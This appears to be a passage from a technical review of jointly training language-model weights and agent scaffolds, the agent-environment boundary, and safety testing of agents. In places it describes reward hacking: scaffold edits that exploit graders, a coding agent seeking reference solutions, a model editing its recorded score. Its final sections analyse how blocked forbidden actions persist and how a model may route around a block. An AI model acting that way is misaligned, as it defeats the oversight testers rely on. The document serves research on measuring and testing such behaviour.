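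In these tests, the writer was scored on the same tasks whose failures it had seen. A stricter test gave it ten failures per benchmark and applied its patch to all the other tasks, and success still rose by 8.9 points. Under the same conditions, patches by a much larger untrained model, Qwen3.5-397B, lowered success by 4.3 points. But the larger model wrote its patch without seeing a rerun, while a search like the one in *Meta-Harness* lets the proposer see how each edit performed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a small trained writer beats a strong model that can search.

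### Which part limits the score

Kim and colleagues built *WHALE* to improve the weights and the scaffold in turn. One cycle trains the weights for 0.6 of a pass over the training tasks, using only successful attempts, and then runs six rounds of *Meta-Harness* search with the new weights. Claude Opus 4.7 proposes three scaffolds per round. The task models are small, with two billion weights for search and mathematics and four billion for chess puzzles.

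| Average success on test tasks | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold search only | 38.29% | 0.42% | 19.82% |
| Weight training only | 38.27% | 15.42% | 22.17% |
| Alternating, with only prompts open to search | 35.34% | 17.92% | 25.68% |
| Alternating, with the whole scaffold open to search | 48.34% | 24.79% | 29.83% |

Each single-part method got about as much training or search as the alternating run used on that part, so the alternating run had roughly their combined budget. On search questions, it still reached its best score after fewer attempts by the task model than weight training alone (382,464 compared with 530,432). In mathematics, it used more attempts (720,384 compared with 645,120).

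On search questions, scaffold search matched weight training's best score using 30,720 attempts, 5.79% as many as weight training used. That figure leaves out the 40 sessions in which Opus 4.7 read records and wrote code. Opus is far larger than the model it was helping, so the true compute saving is smaller and could be negative.

Scaffold search and weight training fixed different problems. Scaffold search raised the share of attempts that retrieved a passage with the answer from 26.88% to 60.61%, while weight training raised it only modestly. Weight training did more to help the model extract the answer from such a passage. At its best, the trained model answered correctly in 79.93% of the attempts that retrieved one, against 57.28% for the original model in the improved scaffolds.

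In the starting scaffold, the original agent ran out of turns on the question about Octavie Coudreau's husband and failed it in all eight attempts. After alternating updates to the weights and the scaffold, the agent solved it in all eight, in a scaffold that allowed three searches and four turns and listed the titles already found. Weight training cannot add a turn, so the 38.27% it reached is a ceiling for this model in the starting scaffold. A developer who took that figure for the model's overall limit would have underestimated it by ten points.

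In mathematics, the model's weights limited performance. The untrained model ran out of tokens in 95.83% of its attempts. Scaffold search introduced changes meant to cap its responses and recover a final answer, but the agent still solved only 2 of 480 test attempts. Training the weights taught the model to stop earlier, which cut the share of overlong attempts to 30.83% and produced 74 successes.

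Even there, editing the scaffold became worthwhile once training had changed the weights a little. After the first short round of training, a search with 4,608 attempts raised the share of responses with a readable final answer from 0.83% to 4.38%. With the original weights, a search with ten times as many attempts had raised it only to 0.63%.

### Long phases and short phases

Kim and colleagues tried combining the methods in sequence, finishing training before searching for a scaffold, with the full budget for each part. This reached 43.02% on search questions and 15.63% in mathematics, 5.32 and 9.16 points below the alternating run. They argue that a long phase adapts one part too closely to a version of the other that is about to change.

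In the one-weight model, for example, the model almost stops searching after long training with the poor retriever, so if a scaffold optimizer then tried the good retriever, the score would barely rise. If training had stopped early, while the model still searched 45% of the time, the switch would have raised the score from 31% to 58%. The optimizer would have kept the good retriever, and further training would have raised the score to 80%.

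A long search can also overfit its 256 search tasks. In the mathematics run, the scaffold's score on those tasks kept rising for much of the final search, but on the test problems the search added one success in 480 attempts.

Kim and colleagues didn't try searching for a scaffold first and training the model afterwards. In their two-stage run, the weights never trained in the finished scaffold, which leaves another possible explanation for the result. Starting with the scaffold search would probably have worked better for search questions, where the starting scaffold was the main obstacle. In the HarnessAdapt-RL experiment, a new model trained from the start in a finished scaffold did about as well as one trained while the scaffold changed.

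The best fixed schedule in both domains trained for 0.2 of a pass before each six-round search. It scored 50.09% on search questions and 28.33% in mathematics. A version that ended each phase when its training score stopped improving did better on search questions, at 52.82%, but worse in mathematics, at 26.46%.

Phases can also be too short. With 0.2 of a pass and two rounds of search, the mathematics run became unstable and had to stop. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a scaffold that scored well by luck, to which the weights then adapted. Luck can affect the scores because each candidate gets only one attempt at each of the 256 tasks. If all 18 candidates from six rounds had a true success rate of 40% on every task, the highest score among them would still average about 45.6%. More rounds don't measure any candidate more accurately, so their advantage must come from finding better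 scaffolds. Repeating the test for the top few candidates would guard against luck more directly.

The schedule comparison is noisy. Kim and colleagues report each run's best test score, which favours runs with more chances to score well by luck, and the mathematics test has only 60 problems.

### When the two parts grow apart

Wu and colleagues saw a much worse failure on ALFWorld when they trained the Solver and the Engineer in long alternating phases. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%.

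The scaffold and the Solver's weights both changed at every stage, so these scores can't be used to tell which one caused the problem. To find out, the researchers kept the second-stage scaffold fixed and tested it with the Solver's weights from the second and third stages. They then tested the same weights without any learned scaffold.

| Solver weights | Without the learned scaffold | With the second-stage scaffold | Effect of the scaffold |
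|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 |
| Third stage | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 |
| Change | −34.5 | −47.5 | −13.0 |

In the fixed scaffold, changing from the earlier weights to the later ones lowers the score by 47.5 points. Without that scaffold, the same change lowers it by 34.5 points, so this much is lost ability in the Solver. The other 13.0 points are lost compatibility, because the same code lowers the score more with the later weights than with the earlier ones. This 13.0-point loss is the interaction effect from the previous section.

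One task was to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The scaffold was supposed to track the Solver's progress, but a line of code looked for the last action in the wrong place. As a result, the scaffold did not register that the sponge was already clean and kept sending the Solver back to clean it. The earlier Solver finished in 14 turns despite this bug. The later Solver, with different weights, took 14 turns without the scaffold, but with it went back and forth until it reached the limit of 50.

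Still, this kind of incompatibility doesn't directly explain why the alternating run collapsed. By the third stage the Engineer had written a new scaffold, and the Solver scored 48.5% in it, about the same as the 48.0% it scored without one. The new scaffold had removed the 17-point penalty, but the Solver's loss of ability remained. Wu and colleagues suspect that training in unsuitable scaffolds caused that loss. This is plausible, since a Solver they trained without any learned scaffold reached 89.5%, but they didn't isolate the cause.

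Their joint method trains both models on the same attempts and reached 97.0%. It adds four measures to the shared reward:

- The networks that predict each model's reward also receive information about its current partner.
- Those predictions use a separate scale for each model.
- An attempt counts for more or less depending on how likely the partner would now be to produce its part of it.
- The Solver gets three updates for every two of the Engineer's.

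With only the shared reward and none of the four measures, joint training reached 88.5%, slightly below training the Solver alone. Adding any one of the measures raised this to between 91.5% and 92.5%. The result was 90.5% when the Engineer kept writing scaffolds but didn't learn.

Much of the final advantage came from the scaffold. The finished Solver scored 96.5% with a scaffold from late in the same run and 91.5% without a scaffold, which was only two points above the Solver trained alone.

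The comparison with other groups' methods is weaker. Wu and colleagues compare their 97.0% with the 84.0% that Shao and colleagues reported for a fine-tuned model with a trained scaffold writer. But Wu and colleagues' scores by task type are consistent with a test of exactly 200 tasks, whereas Shao and colleagues used 500. The gains were also much smaller on other tasks. The joint method scored 45.8% on WebShop, compared with 43.4% for Wu and colleagues' own run of *WHALE*, and 68.0% on the database tasks, compared with 65.3%.

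### Joint training against training one part

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a coding model with 35 billion weights, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, propose changes to its own scaffold. In each of two rounds, their method, Self-HPO, searches over six candidate scaffolds and then trains the model with 50 GRPO updates. After the first round, the search uses only tasks that the model never solved during training, so it targets the model's current weaknesses. They also tried Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as the proposer.

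| What changes | Proposer of scaffold changes | SWE-bench Verified | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 61.0% | 57.8% |
| Scaffold only | The model itself | 65.2% | 60.1% |
| Weights only | – | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| Both | The model itself | 69.5% | 64.8% |
| Scaffold only | Opus 4.8 | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Both | Opus 4.8 | 71.6% | 66.3% |

Changing both the model and the scaffold gave the best result with either proposer. It also left fewer tasks without a learning signal. Near the end of training, 6.5% of the groups contained no successes, while the share was mostly between 11% and 17% when the scaffold stayed fixed.

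Wei and colleagues also tested the jointly trained agent's scaffold and weights separately. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold added 3.5 points to the original model, and the weights added 3.4 points in the original scaffold. Together they added 8.5 points, an interaction of 1.6 points. Joint training still added less than the combined 10.7 points from training only the weights (6.5) and searching only for a scaffold (4.2). Part of the interaction reflects the jointly trained weights' specialization to their own scaffold. In the original scaffold, they scored 64.4%, 3.1 points below weights that had trained there throughout.

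Two other projects support changing both the model and the scaffold but offer less detail on how to divide the credit. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) treats scaffold editing as a kind of reinforcement learning without gradients, in which an edit is an action and the test score is the reward. The same dangers apply, including edits that exploit the grader or fix one task but break another. Training the model on attempts from successive scaffolds added 4.7% to what scaffold changes alone had achieved.

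In *SIA*, Hebbar and colleagues let a language model choose at each step between editing the scaffold and training the weights. On a test of classifying Chinese criminal charges, scaffold edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and weight training then raised it to 70.1%. The main comparison has no run with weight training alone, so the 20.1-point gain measures only what weight training adds after the scaffold edits. The result may also be too high, because the paper describes the training attempts as scripts run against the test cases.

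Whether the weights or the scaffold seem to matter more depends partly on which model writes the scaffold changes. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, weight training averaged 61.9%. Scaffold search averaged 60.1% when the task model wrote its own scaffold changes and 63.5% when Opus 4.8 wrote them, with the same task model, starting scaffold and benchmarks.

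## Which unit training optimizes

Asking what training optimizes combines three questions: what the procedure changes, what the reward measures, and what the result is fitted to. The answers differ even when the scaffold h is fixed. The procedure changes only the weights θ, but the reward measures the weights and scaffold together, because J(θ, h) depends on both. The resulting weights are fitted to that scaffold, since training in another one would generally have produced different weights.

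| Procedure | What it changes | What the reward measures | What the result is fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in one scaffold | The weights | The pair | That scaffold |
| Training in many scaffolds | The weights | Each pair in turn | That mixture of scaffolds |
| Scaffold search with frozen weights | The scaffold | The pair | Those weights |
| Alternating training and search | Both | The pair | For each part, a recent version of the other |

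People who disagree about which unit training optimizes are often answering different questions from this table. But the choice of unit affects practical matters, such as whether someone expects an agent's good behaviour to continue after a move to new software.

### The case for the weights

The simplest view is that training optimizes the weights, because nothing else changes. The gradient has an entry for every weight and none for the retriever, and the scaffold's code is the same after training as before.

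Reinforcement learning theory seems to support this view. Sutton and Barto's widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides every problem into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Its rule, given in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is that the environment includes "anything that cannot be changed arbitrarily by the agent". A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually count as environment, as do an animal's muscles. So does the computation of the reward, even if it happens inside the animal's body. By this rule, a scaffold's parser or turn limit is also part of the environment.

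Recent work on language models often makes the same division. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats the models as "learnable policies" inside decision-making loops. He and colleagues group the scaffold's internal state with the environment's state, outside the model. The model receives only the prompts that the scaffold builds, and training optimizes its responses to them. They also want developers to train models in the scaffold they will deploy, to narrow the gap between training and use. This matters largely because training can produce different weights in different scaffolds.

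The weights view identifies what training changes but not which scaffolds the change helps in. In the ALFWorld experiment described earlier, training improved one model's performance in one scaffold but made it worse in another, where the tools were regrouped.

Sutton and Barto's rule also supports the weights view less than it seems to. During an attempt, a model can't change its own weights. It controls only the tokens it writes, so under the rule the boundary is at the tokens, which leaves open what learning improves. The boundary also depends on which decisions a designer wants to study. In one of their examples, the agent sets target temperatures for a vat of bacteria and leaves the heating elements to other controllers. In another, the agent sets the voltages of a robot arm's motors directly. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, pedal movements, tyre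 torques or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer.

### The case for the pair

Nobody uses the weights without some scaffold, and no grader scores them alone. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* uses "harness" for the whole shell of model, tools, prompt and runtime, and calls it "the actual unit of deployment" in products such as Codex and Claude Code. In simplified notation, it describes the agent's behaviour as

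P(a | o) = π(a | h(o); θ),  a ∈ A(h)

Here o is the raw situation, h(o) is the prompt the scaffold makes from it, and A(h) is the set of actions the scaffold allows. The same weights in two scaffolds therefore give two different rules for turning situations into actions. The survey concludes that training in a different scaffold produces a different policy in the operational sense. This use of "policy" is broader than the definition in the first section.

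*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a benchmark score cannot be attributed to the weights alone, because the scaffold helps cause the agent's behaviour. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* goes further and concludes that training "produces a model-harness pair". It represents the deployed agent as the final weights together with the final tools and hooks.

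That conclusion fits HarnessAdapt-RL, where the scaffold changed in response to results. Ordinary training grades the model and scaffold together but optimizes only the weights for a given scaffold, so the resulting pair can still be poor. In the *WHALE* experiment, a search agent with only its weights trained scored ten points lower than one whose weights and scaffold both changed.

The argument from grading also makes the unit too broad. A score depends on the document store, the tasks, the grader and the state of the servers, so the same reasoning would make all of them part of the unit. Moreover, the graded system is not always the deployed one. During the first pass of HarnessAdapt-RL's training, every task came with skills, which are short texts of advice from a teacher model. The reward therefore measured the weights, the scaffold and the skills together, but the developers removed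 the skills before deployment.

### What moving the boundary changes

Whether the scaffold counts as agent or environment makes no difference to the training algorithm. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) illustrates this with programs that learn to play video games from screen images. A pre-processing step usually shrinks the images first. That step can count as part of the environment, which then delivers small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones. The program makes the same calculations either way, but the theoretical value of the best action in each state can differ.

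Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one possible action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. A processing step makes A and B look identical to the learner, which predicts 0.5 for both. If that step counts as part of the environment, 0.5 is the correct prediction, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If the step counts as part of the agent, the correct values are 1 and 0, so the predictions are wrong and the same theorem guarantees only −0.5, although the data, the learner and the actual reward are the same.

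Jiang analyzed algorithms that learn the value of actions, which GRPO doesn't do. But the policy gradient also doesn't depend on where the boundary is drawn, because the scaffold's terms have zero derivative with respect to θ on either side of it.

The boundary between agent and environment does affect whether a trained agent counts as optimal. In the one-weight model with the poor retriever, never searching scores 40%. That is the best possible score if the retriever is part of the environment. If the retriever is part of the agent, the best possible score is 80%, with the good retriever, so the same agent is not optimal.

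As a model grows, it may also gain control over things that used to lie outside the boundary. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control and understanding grow. The coding model in Self-HPO is a partial example, because it proposes changes to its own scaffold but test scores determine which changes stay.

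### The case for the larger process

A third view is that the unit is the whole process that revises the agent in response to results, including the training algorithm, any search program and the developers. Unlike the weights view and the pair view, it accounts for where the scaffold came from. Someone chose the scaffold's prompt, tools and turn limit, often after seeing earlier versions fail.

In HarnessAdapt-RL, for example, the scaffold began to run tests automatically as the model tested its own code less. These changes make more sense as parts of one process that favours repairs that pass than they do separately, when the change in the weights looks like a useful habit weakening and the change in the scaffold looks like a convenient new feature.

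Continuing to revise the scaffold also seems to have helped. In a comparison run, the researchers fixed the scaffold after the first pass and trained only the weights during the second. The run with continued revision finished 2.2 points higher on Verified, 4.6 on Multilingual and 2.0 on Pro.

*HarnessForge* (2026) also develops the weights and the scaffold together, and uses training in a fixed scaffold as a baseline. It tests whether a scaffold discovered on one set of tool-use tasks works with new tools and environments. This treats the scaffold, like trained weights, as able to generalize to new tasks.

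But a process with several selection rules may not optimize any single quantity. GRPO updates the model to increase reward, while HarnessAdapt-RL can also accept a scaffold change that leaves the pass rate the same but makes more attempts usable for training. Such a change helps future updates without improving the current agent. Human developers also consider cost, speed and convenience. If a researcher writes a prompt once and never compares it with another, the prompt hasn't been selected at all.

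The process view therefore needs evidence that someone compared alternatives and kept the better one. Without that evidence, the view can explain any scaffold after the fact but doesn't predict the next one.

### Which parts would have been different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that can be applied to all three views. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

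The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slides to the other side otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Suppose the cheese is then moved so that it is on the left 90% of the time. A mouse that can learn about the change before settling on a rule will go left, but one that has already settled on its rule will keep going right and get the cheese only 30% of the time.

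Kenton and colleagues apply the same distinction to machines. An existing thermostat doesn't adapt if someone turns its heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Likewise, in reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because its weights are frozen.

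The test can also show which parts of a search agent owe their form to their effects on the score:

| System | Change in its effects | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | The retriever becomes poor after training | Only if the model's context reveals the change and the model responds |
| Weights and training algorithm | The retriever is poor from the start | Yes, training makes the model search less |
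| Fixed scaffold with a two-turn limit | Tasks now need three turns | No |
| Scaffold and search program | Tasks now need three turns | Yes, if the program can change the limit and finds a better one |

When the scaffold is fixed, the test supports the weights view, as long as the training algorithm is included, because fixed code adds nothing that adapts. When a developer or a search program revises the scaffold based on results, the test supports the larger process. The test gives the least support to the weights and scaffold alone, even though that pair is what users receive.

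The first row is more complicated for language models than for thermostats. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because humans adapt when someone tells them about a change. A frozen language model can also read in its prompt that a tool has changed. In the ALFWorld experiment, one trained model kept writing mostly invalid calls to regrouped tools, even though its prompt described them correctly. Another model, trained and tested in a richer scaffold, nearly always used the right format. By this test, a frozen model can adapt to some changes but not others.

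A further step in the test separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice. Likewise, if a grader gave every answer the same score, training would no longer respond to the retriever's quality. Training therefore adapts to the retriever only because the retriever affects the score.

Kenton and colleagues also show that one system can have more than one accurate description. In actor-critic learning, one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts rewards, similar to PPO's second network. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals. The actor's goal is to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. A coarser model contains a single agent that pursues the reward.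 Descriptions of the weights, the pair and the process could likewise be accurate at different levels of detail.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their test treats some variables as "mechanisms", which set how other variables behave, without defining what makes something a mechanism. Essentially the same system can then contain an agent in one model and none in another. The paper also considers the test theoretical rather than practical, but parts of it are feasible at least in agent training, because a developer can change a retriever and train again.

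In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no test could avoid such choices. To call something an agent, an observer has to decide where its boundary lies, which causes count, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For example, a frozen policy is adaptive if its output only has to vary with its input, but not if the same input must also be able to lead to different behaviour. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose among frames.

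The most useful choice of unit depends on what one wants to predict. Anyone predicting how a scaffold edit will change a score has to include the scaffold in the unit. For predicting what a company's next agent will do, it may be more useful to include the developers and their selection rules.

### Whether the model pursues the reward

Even if training optimizes the weights for reward, the trained model need not be trying to get reward. Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimization target, because it reinforces whatever computation led to it. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* discusses this claim. Reward enters the update formula through the advantage A, which scales changes to the weights. The update can strengthen a habit of searching and copying a name from a passage without making the model care about its score.

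Suppose one model aims to answer questions correctly and another aims to satisfy the grader. If they write the same text in every training attempt, they receive the same rewards. They may behave differently in a scaffold that lets the model edit its recorded score, but J(θ, h) doesn't measure this difference if no training scaffold allows such edits.

The writer gwern disagrees with Turner and considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum. The question asks for proofs or experiments that would establish when this is true.

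The update formula supports a limited version of Turner's claim, that a model can earn high reward without pursuing it, but it doesn't show that models never pursue reward. Language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about them if it leads to better scores. Cheating doesn't prove that a model pursues reward, either. The coding agent in He and colleagues' study could have looked for the reference solution to get a high score, or just because that was the easiest way to finish the task.

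The discussion of target states and success metrics also distinguishes agents by when they learn. An agent with a training cut-off stops learning once it is deployed and only chooses actions, while a continual learner keeps learning as it acts. Cursor's Composer is in between, because each released version has fixed weights but users' reactions can lead to a new version within hours. The process as a whole keeps adapting to reward even if no single version represents reward as a goal.

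### An analogy from biology

Biologists have had a similar debate about what natural selection acts on. Richard Dawkins used the term "replicators" for things that get copied, such as genes. David Hull used "interactors" for things that interact with their environment as a unit, such as organisms. An organism's success affects which genes get copied, so both matter to selection, in different ways. By analogy, the weights carry changes from one update to the next, while the model and scaffold together perform the tasks.

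This is only a loose analogy. Genes help build the organism around them, but weights don't build their scaffold, which a developer can replace quickly. Natural selection acts on variation that arises regardless of whether it will be useful, while a gradient gives a direction for improving one set of weights. Scaffold search is closer to natural selection because it copies code, varies it and keeps the versions that score well, so the code is a replicator too. But a language model usually writes the variations in response to earlier failures, so they are also directed at improvement.

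The analogy with evolution also does little to explain how a model acquires goals. People learn most of their goals from feedback during their lives instead of being born with them, according to the discussion of target states and success metrics.

### What a safety test covers

Suppose testers run an agent 300 times and it never completes a forbidden download. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Like any agent test result, this applies only to the same weights in the same scaffold, on tasks like those tested.

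The scaffold may be responsible for the entire result. If the model tries the download in 20% of runs and code blocks it every time, a test that counts completed downloads will record none, even though the model tried about 60 times. Without the block, a model with the same weights would try just as often, provided its inputs up to that point were the same. Safety tests should therefore record what the model tries to do as well as what the agent accomplishes.

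If an agent completes a dangerous task in one scaffold, its weights can produce the necessary text, at least in the contexts that scaffold supplies. Failure is harder to interpret because the cause may be a missing ability, a short turn limit or a broken parser. A test in a weak scaffold is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

If users can't change a finished product's scaffold, testing the model and scaffold together may be enough. A company that releases weights or sells access to a model can't know every scaffold its customers will build, so it should test several, including some designed to get the most out of the model. The worst result across these scaffolds is more informative than the average, because users who want to cause harm can choose their scaffold.

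### When a scaffold change calls for retesting

With the weights fixed, a scaffold edit can change the probability of a trajectory only through the scaffold's factors S from the derivation. If the new code builds the same prompts and responds to every model output in the same way, the distribution of trajectories stays the same and the agent doesn't need new runs. A new prompt, tool, document store, summary method, parser or turn limit can change that distribution, but a faster log viewer shouldn't.

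Developers can check some of this with little effort by replaying recorded model outputs and tool results through the new code. If the resulting prompts differ, the agent needs retesting. Matching prompts are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the recordings contain only situations that came up before.

Some changes matter even if every prompt stays the same. For example, a command that deletes a database table may print the same message in a test copy as in a company's live system. The model's behaviour is the same in both, but the consequences differ, so testers can keep the old records and have to judge them again by the new consequences.

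The size of an edit to the tools doesn't reliably predict its effect on scores. In the ALFWorld study, renaming all the tools lowered the larger model's scores by at most about six points. Merging them into fewer tools lowered one score by 53 points, although the agent could still perform the same household actions.

A scaffold that passed its tests with one version of a model may need new tests with the next, even if its code stays the same. In the *JoMoHa* experiment, the same learned scaffold lowered an earlier model's score by 4 points and a later model's score by 17.

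### Why a rule in the code may not become a habit

A scaffold can prevent an action without making the model less inclined to try it. If a blocked attempt doesn't lower the reward, training puts almost no pressure on the model to stop trying, as with the blocked downloads described earlier.

Suppose the model tries a forbidden shortcut with probability 0.2. It succeeds 50% of the time when it doesn't try the shortcut, and 48% of the time when it tries and is blocked, because the blocked try uses up a turn. The one-weight formula gives a gradient towards trying of 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.48 − 0.50) = −0.0032. If training continues in a scaffold without the block, and the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time, the gradient becomes 0.16 × (0.90 − 0.50) = +0.064, which is twenty times as large and favors the shortcut.

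Kenton and colleagues analyze a related case, in which a human can override an agent's decisions. The best policy generally depends on how the override works. A model trained with a block on an action may likewise learn to avoid that action, or to use another route that the block doesn't cover. Either way, the model can adapt to the block without learning a general rule against the action.

Training can create stronger pressure by penalizing the attempt itself. With a penalty of 0.5, the gradient in the example becomes 0.16 × (0.48 − 0.50 − 0.50) = −0.083, about 26 times as strong as with the block alone. This works only if the grader detects the attempt, and a model could learn to avoid the penalized action in some contexts but not in others.

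The automatic tests in HarnessAdapt-RL are a harmless example of the same division, since in another scaffold the checking would depend on the model's habits. Developers who rely on a safety block can remove it in an isolated sandbox, where the forbidden action can't cause harm, to see what their model does without it.
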